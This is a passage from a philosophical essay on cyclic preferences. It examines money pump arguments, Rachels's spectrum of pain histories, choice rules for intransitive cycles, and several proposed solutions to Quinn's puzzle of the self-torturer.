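Dougherty describes a money pump that doesn't rely on backward induction. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, however much of each she has. She is offered three trades, which let her swap each pint for a pint of the flavour she prefers to it, and she must pay a little for the first. Each trade is an improvement for her whether or not she makes the other two, so she makes all three. She ends up with a pint of each flavour, as before, and less money.

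The argument assumes that one choice does not influence the next and that the goods come in several units. Dougherty accepts that it does not cover indivisible alternatives. It therefore does not apply to whole histories, since a person has only one life to trade.

### Paying before the trading starts

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed a simpler scheme, the *Upfront Money Pump*. Ann again starts with ticket A. The trader first offers to go away if she pays him $1. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B, then A for C, and finally A for D. The dealing ends as soon as she accepts an offer.

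| Offer | If she accepts, she ends up with | If she refuses, she ends up with | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: A for D | D | A | Accept |
| 3: A for C | C | D | Accept |
| 2: A for B | B | C | Accept |
| 1: pay $1 and keep A | A − $1 | B | Accept |

Ann pays $1 for a ticket she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer. She is in effect paying to protect herself from her own later choices, because she knows she would take D at the end.

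The advantage of this design is that Ann needs to trust her own rationality only at points she can reach without having chosen irrationally, because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealing. Suppose she could rationally reach the fourth offer. She would then take D, so refusing C at the third offer would have been irrational, and she could not have reached the fourth rationally. Applied to the third offer and then to the second, the same argument shows that she cannot rationally reach either, so she has to accept the first.

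The scheme extends to a cycle of any length. With 1,001 histories, the trader makes 1,001 offers and charges for only the first. He can also choose where in the cycle to begin. If Ann starts with D, he asks for money to let her keep it, then offers A, B and C in turn. She would end up with A if she refused to pay, so she will pay up to what it is worth to her to have the mild headache instead of the agony.

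Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a series of about a hundred million offers that repeatedly goes round a three-item cycle. The first offer costs slightly more than $1,000,000, and each later offer is a cent cheaper than the one before. The agent accepts the first offer if a one-cent difference never reverses her preferences, however much she would already be paying.

### Must Ann be irrational if she pays?

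To get from Ann's payment to the conclusion that her preferences are irrational, Gustafsson relies on six assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means for Ann |
|---|---|
| Preferences have a margin | She would pay at least a little to have A instead of B |
| Limited backward induction | If she has made no irrational choices, she chooses rationally and expects to go on doing so |
| Separability | What she should choose depends only on what she can still reach, not on past offers or plans |
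| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for something she could keep for free |
| No rational luck | If her preferences would force her into irrationality in some possible situation, they are irrational even if she never faces it |
| Possibility | Someone could face this series of offers |

The fifth assumption makes it irrelevant that Ann is unlikely to meet such a trader.

Many critics reject separability, including Edward McClennen, who recommends *resolute choice*, which means picking a plan and sticking to it. Ann could decide at the start to keep A and then refuse every offer, including the final offer of D. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises the related objection that separability makes people ignore their past choices.

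Gustafsson asks what Ann wants when the trader finally offers her D. If she still prefers D to A, following her plan means acting against a preference that takes account of everything she cares about. If making the plan has changed her preference, she has escaped exploitation only by giving up her cyclic preferences. She might instead prefer to keep A because she values sticking to her plans. Gustafsson considers that irrational, since merely having made a plan gives her no reason to follow it. This last claim is the most doubtful of the three, because many people seem to value keeping their resolutions for its own sake.

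Rabinowicz agrees that a resolute person can avoid the pump, but he regards resoluteness as a useful ability that rationality does not require. He compares someone without it to a married couple with shared property. Suppose the wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader can swap x for y with her, y for z with him, and z for x with her, charging each time. The couple loses money, but neither partner has cyclic preferences or makes an irrational choice. However, the comparison does not fully excuse Ann, because the couple loses through a disagreement between two people, whereas Ann has the same preferences at every offer.

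Rabinowicz also doubts that exploitability proves irrationality, and his example is about belief. Suppose Ann thinks there is a one in five chance that someone will brainwash her tonight into believing that rain next week is only 50 per cent likely. She thinks that if this happens, the real chance of rain will be 75 per cent. A bookmaker sells her two bets at prices she considers fair:

- For $1, she gets $5 if the brainwashing happens.
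- For $15, she gets $20 if it rains, with a full refund if the brainwashing does not happen.

If there is no brainwashing, she loses $1. If there is, she makes $4 on the first bet but loses $5 on the second, because she sells it back for $10, which then seems a fair price to her. She therefore loses $1 either way, even though her present beliefs are perfectly reasonable. Foreseeing this does not protect her if the bookmaker adds a small reward to each bet and will offer the last deal whether or not she accepts the others.

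By analogy, cyclic preferences might be rational if they rest on good grounds. Rabinowicz admits that the analogy is imperfect, because Ann expects the brainwashing to damage her judgement but does not expect her preferences about headaches to get worse. Still, the example shows that an attitude can be both exploitable and well founded. Whether this helps Rachels depends on how good the grounds for his judgements are, and we cannot learn that from the pump.

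### Can anyone trade whole histories?

The example of Ann's tickets has a difficulty, because a complete history already includes every trade and payment she makes. The history in which she keeps A for free is different from the one in which she goes round the cycle and finishes with A and $96, so she never returns to the history she started with. And no one can live through one history and then swap it for another.

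The forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* presents the first point as a dilemma. If the labels A, B, C and D cover everything Ann cares about, she does not care about the lost money, so going round the cycle leaves her no worse off in her own view. If she does care about money, the labels have to include it. A with $100 and A with $96 are then different items, and her trades never bring her back to the first. The post adds that an agent who plans ahead would see that the last item is worse than the first and avoid ending up with it.

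The dilemma is a fair criticism of the way people often describe money pumps, but the argument survives it. Gustafsson starts from final outcomes, which include everything the agent cares about. The Upfront Money Pump needs only this ranking:

A − $1 ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A ≻ A − $1

It also needs a situation in which Ann could end up with any of these five outcomes. She does not have to return to anything. Planning ahead does not help her here, because it is the reason she pays.

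The second point, that nobody can swap a life already lived, doesn't apply to trades between prospects, which take place before anyone lives any of the histories. A commenter called fbacus describes such trades in a reply to the post. Suppose you have a ticket for a red shirt next Monday, and you prefer yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. You swap the red ticket for a yellow one, swap that for a green one, and then pay $1 to get the red one back. You have now chosen a history in which you wear the red shirt and have $1 less, and you rank it below the history in which you made no trades. The example works if you care only about the shirt and the money, but it may fail if you also care about the trades themselves.

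It is sometimes reasonable to care about what you could have had. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, argue that the classic money pump does not apply when an option's value depends on what you reject for it. Someone might prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly if the alternative were mountaineering. Gustafsson replies that staying at home is then two different outcomes, one cowardly and one not. He allows such distinctions only where it is rational to care about them. Without such a limit, anyone could explain away any inconsistency by describing the options more finely.

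This way out does not help Rachels much, because he says that the same history, Z, is worse than Y but better than A. If Z-instead-of-A and Z-instead-of-Y were different histories, his judgements would no longer form a cycle. The pump could then not exploit his preferences, but he would have given up the reversal.

Rachels's twenty-six histories contain only pain and leave no use for money, but a trader can still exploit someone with these preferences by getting them to accept more time in pain. Suppose Ann is about to live through A, a year of agony, and a demon offers her ten years of the same agony instead, with no further offers if she accepts. If she refuses, he will offer to replace A with B, then with C if she refuses B, and so on to Z. She would accept Z rather than keep A, so she would accept Y rather than end up with Z, and so on back to B, a hundred years of slightly milder pain.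 If she would rather have ten years of agony than B, she accepts the first offer and suffers for ten years when she could have suffered for one.

Some chains of histories may not allow a money pump. If two world histories already differed a million years ago, nobody today can choose between them, so no series of offers can include both. Gustafsson calls the possibility of the pump a "substantial" assumption for this kind of reason. People can still have cyclic preferences over such histories, but the money-pump argument would need a further step to show that those preferences are irrational.

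### Harm without a pump

A person with cyclic preferences can be harmed even if she never completes the cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* entry illustrates this with the self-torturer, whose dial never goes back down. Nobody uses him as a money pump, but following his preferences one step at a time still leads him to a setting he likes less than setting 0. Three free trades could harm Ann in the same way, taking her from A to D, from D to C, and from C to B, which she likes less than A.

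Bad results of this kind are weaker evidence of irrationality than a money pump. Gustafsson describes an endless series of offers in which each trade brings more money, but anyone who accepts them all has to give everything back and pay extra. Anyone who stops could have had more by stopping later, so even someone with perfectly sensible preferences must end up with less than she could have had. Gustafsson therefore rests his case on people paying for what they could have kept for free, not on their ending up with less than they could have had.

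### What would a successful pump prove?

If all six assumptions are true, Ann's preferences over the four headaches are irrational as a set, but the argument does not show which of them she should change. No trader could exploit her if she rejected an adjacent step and ranked the headaches D, A, B, C from best to worst, or if she rejected the endpoint judgement and ranked them A, B, C, D.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that avoiding a cycle may have drawbacks too. They regard transitivity as a powerful requirement on choice, but not one that always overrides everything else. To protect herself from a trader she will never meet, Ann might have to give up a judgement that she still finds convincing after long reflection. Gustafsson would reply that he uses the pump only to reveal a conflict in her preferences, not to keep her safe.

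We also learn little from the pump about which headache is worse. It depends on which trades Ann would accept, and it would work just as well if her preferences were whims, like Jones's taste in ice cream. Muñoz describes the money pump as the leading argument in economics and decision theory for transitive *preferences*, but he looks elsewhere to explain why "better than" is transitive.

We could connect preference to betterness by adding the premise that a rational person who knows which of two histories is better always prefers it. If betterness were cyclic, anyone who knew this would then have to be either irrational or exploitable. That would be strange, so those who accept the premise have a reason to doubt that betterness can be cyclic. But Rachels denies that a rational person facing a whole cycle always prefers what is better. He can therefore accept that the money pump shows cyclic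 preferences to be irrational and still believe that betterness among the headaches is cyclic.

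## What should a person with such preferences choose?

Someone who keeps her cyclic preferences still has to act. The usual advice is to choose an option to which she prefers no available alternative. When the available options form a full cycle, none of them meets this condition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example. Jay can take a very stimulating job with low pay (A), a fairly stimulating job with decent pay (B) or an unstimulating job with very high pay (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra pay is too little to make up for the duller work. But he prefers C to A, because C pays so much more. Whichever job he takes, he would rather have one of the others.

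Ann has the same problem if she shares Rachels's judgements and has to pick one of his twenty-six histories. Portmore, following Carlson, considers a theory of rational choice flawed if it leaves someone like her with no permissible option.

### Rules that still pick something

Voting theorists face this difficulty when majorities form a cycle, and some of their rules also work for one person's preferences. To compare the rules, suppose Ann's chain has only five histories, from a year of agony (A) to a very long mild pain (E). Of any two, she prefers the one earlier in the chain, except that she prefers E to A.

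| History | Ann prefers it to | Ann prefers to it |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | E |
| B | C, D, E | A |
| C | D, E | A, B |
| D | E | A, B, C |
| E | A | B, C, D |

One rule is to choose from what voting theorists call the *top cycle*, the smallest set whose members Ann prefers to everything outside it. Here it contains all five histories. If it left any out, some history outside the set would come just before one inside it in the cycle, and Ann would prefer the one outside. The same reasoning applies to a cycle of any length, so this rule never eliminates anything from a cycle that includes every option.

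The rule can even permit a pointless choice. If the list also included a year and a day of agony, Ann would prefer A to this new history but would presumably prefer the new history to B. The new history would therefore be part of the cycle, and the rule would permit it even though she could have the same agony for a day less.

A stricter rule is to choose from the *uncovered set*. History y covers history x if

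y ≻ x, and y ≻ z for every z such that x ≻ z

A history y covers another history x if Ann prefers y to x and also prefers y to everything she prefers x to. The rule excludes every covered history. A covers the year and a day of agony, and B covers C and D, which leaves A, B and E. Ann may then choose either end of the chain, A or E, although she prefers E to A.

She could also count how many other histories each one beats. A and B tie with three each. But if we add two near-copies of E, B beats five histories and A still beats only three. It is hard to see why extra versions of a mild pain should determine whether A is as good a choice as B.

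In the full chain of twenty-six, the uncovered set depends on how far apart two histories must be before Ann's judgement reverses. If Z over A is the only exception, the set contains only A, B and Z. If instead she goes by intensity whenever two histories are at least five places apart, it contains the last nine histories, R to Z. A, the year of agony, is then excluded because J covers it. She prefers J to A and to B, C, D and E, the only histories that A beats. So a person can have a principled reason to avoid the agony without changing any of her preferences, but only if she makes enough judgements like the one about Z and A.

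### Horta's six answers

Horta (2014) considers six answers to the question of which history in a spectrum is best, and argues that rejecting transitivity makes none of them easier to defend and some of them harder.

| Answer | Best history | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Duration decides | A | The longer pain is always worse |
| Intensity decides | Z | The more intense pain is always worse |
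| Expected utility | A | Each step is for the worse, so by transitivity A is better than Z |
| Critical level | For example, M | M is better than both L and N |
| Strongest preference | Z | The preference for Z over A is stronger than any preference between neighbours |
| Special preference | For example, G | G is better than both F and H, for no further reason |

The critical-level answer is awkward for everyone, because whatever makes M better than N also seems to make M worse than L. Horta thinks the strongest-preference answer fails even for someone who accepts cycles, although it looks natural for her. It requires her to compare each history with the next, and without a transitive ranking nothing determines which comes next. If A need not follow Z, she could just as well compare A with Y or X, which she prefers to A even more strongly than she prefers Z to A.

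The expected-utility answer depends on accepting every adjacent step. Someone who gives each doubling of duration equal weight, as in an earlier example, rejects some of the later steps and gets Z as the answer instead.

Only people who reject transitivity can say that there is no fact about which history is best, and Horta finds this an odd answer. He makes a similar case in *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* and concludes that spectrum cases challenge transitivity less than they seem to.

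Temkin largely agrees that rejecting transitivity would not help anyone choose, but replies that rejecting it might still be right. He compares the choice to a moral dilemma in which a mother can save only one of her two children. Some philosophers think she has compelling reasons to save each child and will act wrongly whatever she does. Temkin is right on this point, because a theory of value can be true without being useful for making decisions.

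### Making a plan and keeping to it

Each week the self-torturer decides whether to take $10,000 for a tiny, irreversible increase in current; he never chooses among all his settings at once. Rachels's chain becomes a similar series of choices if Ann starts with Z and someone offers her Y, then X, and so on. Each swap makes her pain slightly more intense but a hundred times shorter, so she wants to accept every offer until she reaches the year of agony.

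In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Quinn argues that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. If he correctly foresaw everything relevant, including his own later preferences, he should still follow his plan when he reaches that point. This departs from the standard theory, under which a person should not pass up something she prefers, all things considered.

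In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) adopts Carlson's rule that the self-torturer should plan to stop at the highest setting he prefers to every lower one. If he cannot tell which setting that is, he should compare settings at regular intervals, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on, using the smallest interval at which he can clearly see his preference reverse. If he prefers 300 to every lower setting on this list, but would rather stop earlier than go to 350, he should stop at 300.

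For Ann, the result again depends on how soon her judgement reverses. If she judges by intensity when histories are at least five places apart, she should stop at V, because she prefers V to W, X, Y and Z but prefers Z to U. If her only exception is preferring Z to A, she should continue to B, a hundred years of pain only slightly less intense than the agony.

The obvious objection is that she will always want to take one more step. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine someone who plans to stop at 25 but changes her mind there and stops at 26, which she prefers. It is hard to say what she did wrong.

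White considers a self-torturer who never makes a plan, assumes he will stop in time, and ends up at 1,000. He has not broken any resolution, but he has surely gone wrong. White therefore proposes that he act as if he had made a reasonable plan, advancing only if that step could have been part of a plan he could rationally have adopted at the start. White justifies this by arguing that someone who could have planned the whole series is responsible for it as well as for each step.

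Portmore objects that the self-torturer cares only about pain and money. If the self-torturer is at setting 900 and prefers 901, it is unclear why a plan he never made should matter to him. The objection is strong if rationality is only a matter of satisfying one's preferences. White can reply that the self-torturer also has preferences between distant settings, and that he ignores these if he compares 901 only with 900.

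### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is a mistake to look for the one step at which the self-torturer goes wrong. They compare him to someone writing a book. She has to spend many hours on it, but no particular minute is necessary. At four o'clock on a Sunday, she could read one more newspaper article and still finish the book. But if she did this every time she preferred reading to writing, she would never finish.

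They call this a *vague project*. The writer must do enough work over the whole period, and she may work at particular moments when she would rather do something else, but she never reaches a minute when she must work. By contrast, someone who has to buy milk on the way home and has passed six of the seven shops on the route without stopping must stop at the seventh.

The self-torturer's vague project is to live relatively free of pain. He has to stop somewhere and may stop early. If he goes all the way to 1,000, the whole pattern is irrational even though no single advance is. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this *top-down irrationality*.

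Their account also allows for one-off choices. Barry has chronic back pain, as bad as the pain at a fairly high setting. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Accepting seems rational, even if he ought to have stopped before that point in a series of such offers. Tenenbaum and Raffman want any solution to respect this difference, a requirement they call *Non-Segmentation*.

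Tenenbaum and Raffman also argue that the standard theory gives bad advice about repeated risks. Suppose every cigarette gives a smoker the same pleasure and adds the same tiny, independent chance of cancer. If that chance is one in 100,000, smoking twenty a day for 27 years brings the total risk to about 86 per cent. Since she faces the same trade-off each time, they say, under the standard theory she may only smoke always or never. But it seems rational to enjoy a few cigarettes and then quit. A defender could reply that the first few usually give more pleasure than the thousandth, although the example assumes otherwise.

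White's main objection is that Tenenbaum and Raffman do not say when the permission applies. Suppose you are writing an article in your office when a nearby nuclear plant starts leaking radiation. Writing is part of a vague project, but you could easily continue at home, and staying would considerably shorten your life, so you should clearly leave. The natural explanation is that you should not pass up a substantial benefit to one project for something that makes no appreciable difference to any other. But if the self-torturer followed that principle, he would take the money every week.

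Other critics question whether the self-torturer has a vague project at all. According to *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), our interest in avoiding pain is graded, since we want less pain rather than some vaguely sufficient level of comfort. Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that their reasoning fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. Portmore objects that Tenenbaum and Raffman tell the self-torturer which series of actions are permissible but not whether to advance this week.

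Tenenbaum defends the approach again in *Rational Powers in Action III*. He considers someone who listens to the radio while baking, and he denies that there must be a last moment at which she can switch it off without harming the cake. But even if he is right, White's question about when the permission applies still needs an answer.

### Andreou on the real puzzle

Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, thinks people usually misdescribe the case as a puzzle about how a series of rational choices leads the self-torturer to a setting he likes less than the one where he began. He likes every setting less than some other, even 0, since he prefers 1. So his preferring another setting to 1,000 cannot by itself explain what is wrong with ending up there.

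Andreou's solution is that people sort options into categories, such as great, acceptable or terrible, as well as comparing them with one another. If the self-torturer could have had something great, it is irrational for him to end up with something terrible. He might think of 300 as great and 1,000 as terrible. Stopping at 300 is then reasonable even though he prefers 301, because his preferences form a cycle and he will prefer another option wherever he stops. In *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, Andreou shares Tenenbaum's general concerns about the standard theory and tries to develop their approach further.

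His categories conflict with his preferences. He prefers each setting from 301 to 1,000 to the one before it, yet the settings go from great to terrible over that range. If the categories have sharp boundaries, at some point he must prefer a setting in a lower category to its neighbour in a higher one. Nebel's badness principle forbids this when the lower category is bad and the higher one is not. Andreou could say that the boundaries are vague, but then the categories do not determine exactly when he should stop.

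The categories are also less useful for Rachels's chain. The self-torturer can choose between comfortable wealth and terrible pain, but all of Ann's histories are bad. She would need finer categories, and people who disagree about whether Z is better than A may also disagree about which category each belongs in.

### Portmore's answer

Portmore returns to Quinn's idea of a resolution and tries to explain why it binds someone who cares only about satisfying his preferences. Quintin has resolved to stop at 50 and is now there, but he prefers 51. He could get to 51 in two ways:

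- He could knock the dial by accident. He does not control whether this happens, so it cannot be something he ought to do.
- He could reconsider his resolution because he wants another $10,000. But he made the resolution to resist exactly this temptation, and nothing relevant has changed. Portmore thinks that reconsidering for this reason would be irrational, and that nobody ought to do something that she can do only by responding badly to her reasons.

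So Quintin prefers 51 to 50, but it is not true that he ought to advance.

Andreou had criticized a broader principle against reconsidering resolutions. Suppose a student books a yoga retreat to stop herself from working on her dissertation over spring break. When the time comes, she cares more about the dissertation. It seems reasonable for her to cancel, even though this defeats the purpose of the booking. Portmore agrees, but points out that her priorities have changed and Quintin's have not.

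On Portmore's view, the self-torturer can start without a resolution and needs one only when advancing without it would risk taking him past every *preferred stopping point*, meaning a setting he prefers to both 0 and 1,000. This deals with White's example of the man who never makes a plan, because he goes wrong by continuing without a resolution once he needs one. The view also lets Barry accept the injection, since he faces only one choice and does not need a resolution.

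The weak point is the rule against reconsidering. Portmore accepts it mainly because it is intuitive, and Gustafsson would deny that having made a plan gives Quintin any reason to follow it. Portmore also concedes that Quintin should take a pill that would make him advance to 51 and then stay there. It is strange that Quintin should take a pill to reach 51 but not turn the dial himself. If he could take another pill every week, the puzzle would start again, unless his resolution ruled out pills too.

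Portmore's definition of a preferred stopping point is also loose. If the self-torturer prefers 700 to both 0 and 1,000, he may resolve to stop there even if he likes 300 much more. And some cycles have no preferred stopping point. Suppose Ann starts with E in the chain of five histories and is offered D, C, B and A in turn. She prefers B, C and D to E, but prefers none of them to A.

### Revising the preferences

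Voorhoeve and Binmore would advise Alice, their version of the self-torturer, to change her cyclic preferences. They would not try to find a good choice for someone who keeps them. Her preferences have the usual problems with cycles, and she also ranks the same settings differently depending on how someone presents the problem to her.

They would have her use the method described earlier, which puts a price on the difference between each setting and a baseline such as setting 0. The best setting is the one she would want the most money to give up in exchange for staying at 0. The method does not work for settings close to 0, because she might again ignore the small difference in pain. If one of those settings could be the best, she should compare it and its main rivals with a setting far from all of them.

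In the earlier example, setting 11 came out better than setting 749 when Alice compared both with setting 0. She can check this by comparing both with setting 1,000, where she has $10 million. She might need another $2 million there to be as well off as at setting 11, but only another $500,000 to be as well off as at setting 749, so setting 11 is again better. If her answers conflict, she revises or discards the judgements she trusts less and repeats the check until the remaining ones agree.

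Voorhoeve and Binmore compare this to how the statistician Leonard Savage responded to a problem from the economist Maurice Allais. Savage's first choices between two pairs of gambles contradicted his own theory. He still felt drawn to those choices, but after describing the gambles in a way he thought was clearer, he decided he had made a mistake and changed his preferences.

Ann could use the same method for Rachels's chain, with years of agony in place of money. She might judge B to be as bad as twenty years of agony and Z to be as bad as six months of it. Since A is one year of agony, she would rank Z best, then A, then B. But if she tried to use Z's mild pain as a second baseline, she might find that no number of years of it would be as bad as A. She would then have to check her ranking against pains in the middle of the chain.

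She cannot decide which judgements to revise simply by changing as few as possible. In the five-history chain, ranking the histories from A down to E changes only one of her ten preferences, while any ranking that keeps E above A changes at least three. But in the full chain, if she lets intensity decide between histories at least five places apart, ranking them from A down to Z changes 231 of her 325 preferences, while ranking them from Z down to A changes only 94.

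Quinn and Portmore object that telling the self-torturer to change his preferences leaves open what he should do with the ones he has. He may also be unable to change them. Voorhoeve and Binmore's method could still help him, because he could use the revised ranking to choose even if he still felt the old preferences.

A harder objection comes from Non-Segmentation. If the revised ranking puts some setting below the one before it, Alice should refuse the extra money even when she faces only that choice. Voorhoeve and Binmore can reply that she would be avoiding a slightly higher chance of discomfort for the rest of her life. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer a similar argument by suggesting that she may care only about how she feels at the moment. Under a revised ranking, Barry could have to turn down $100,000 to avoid a change in his back pain that he would never notice.
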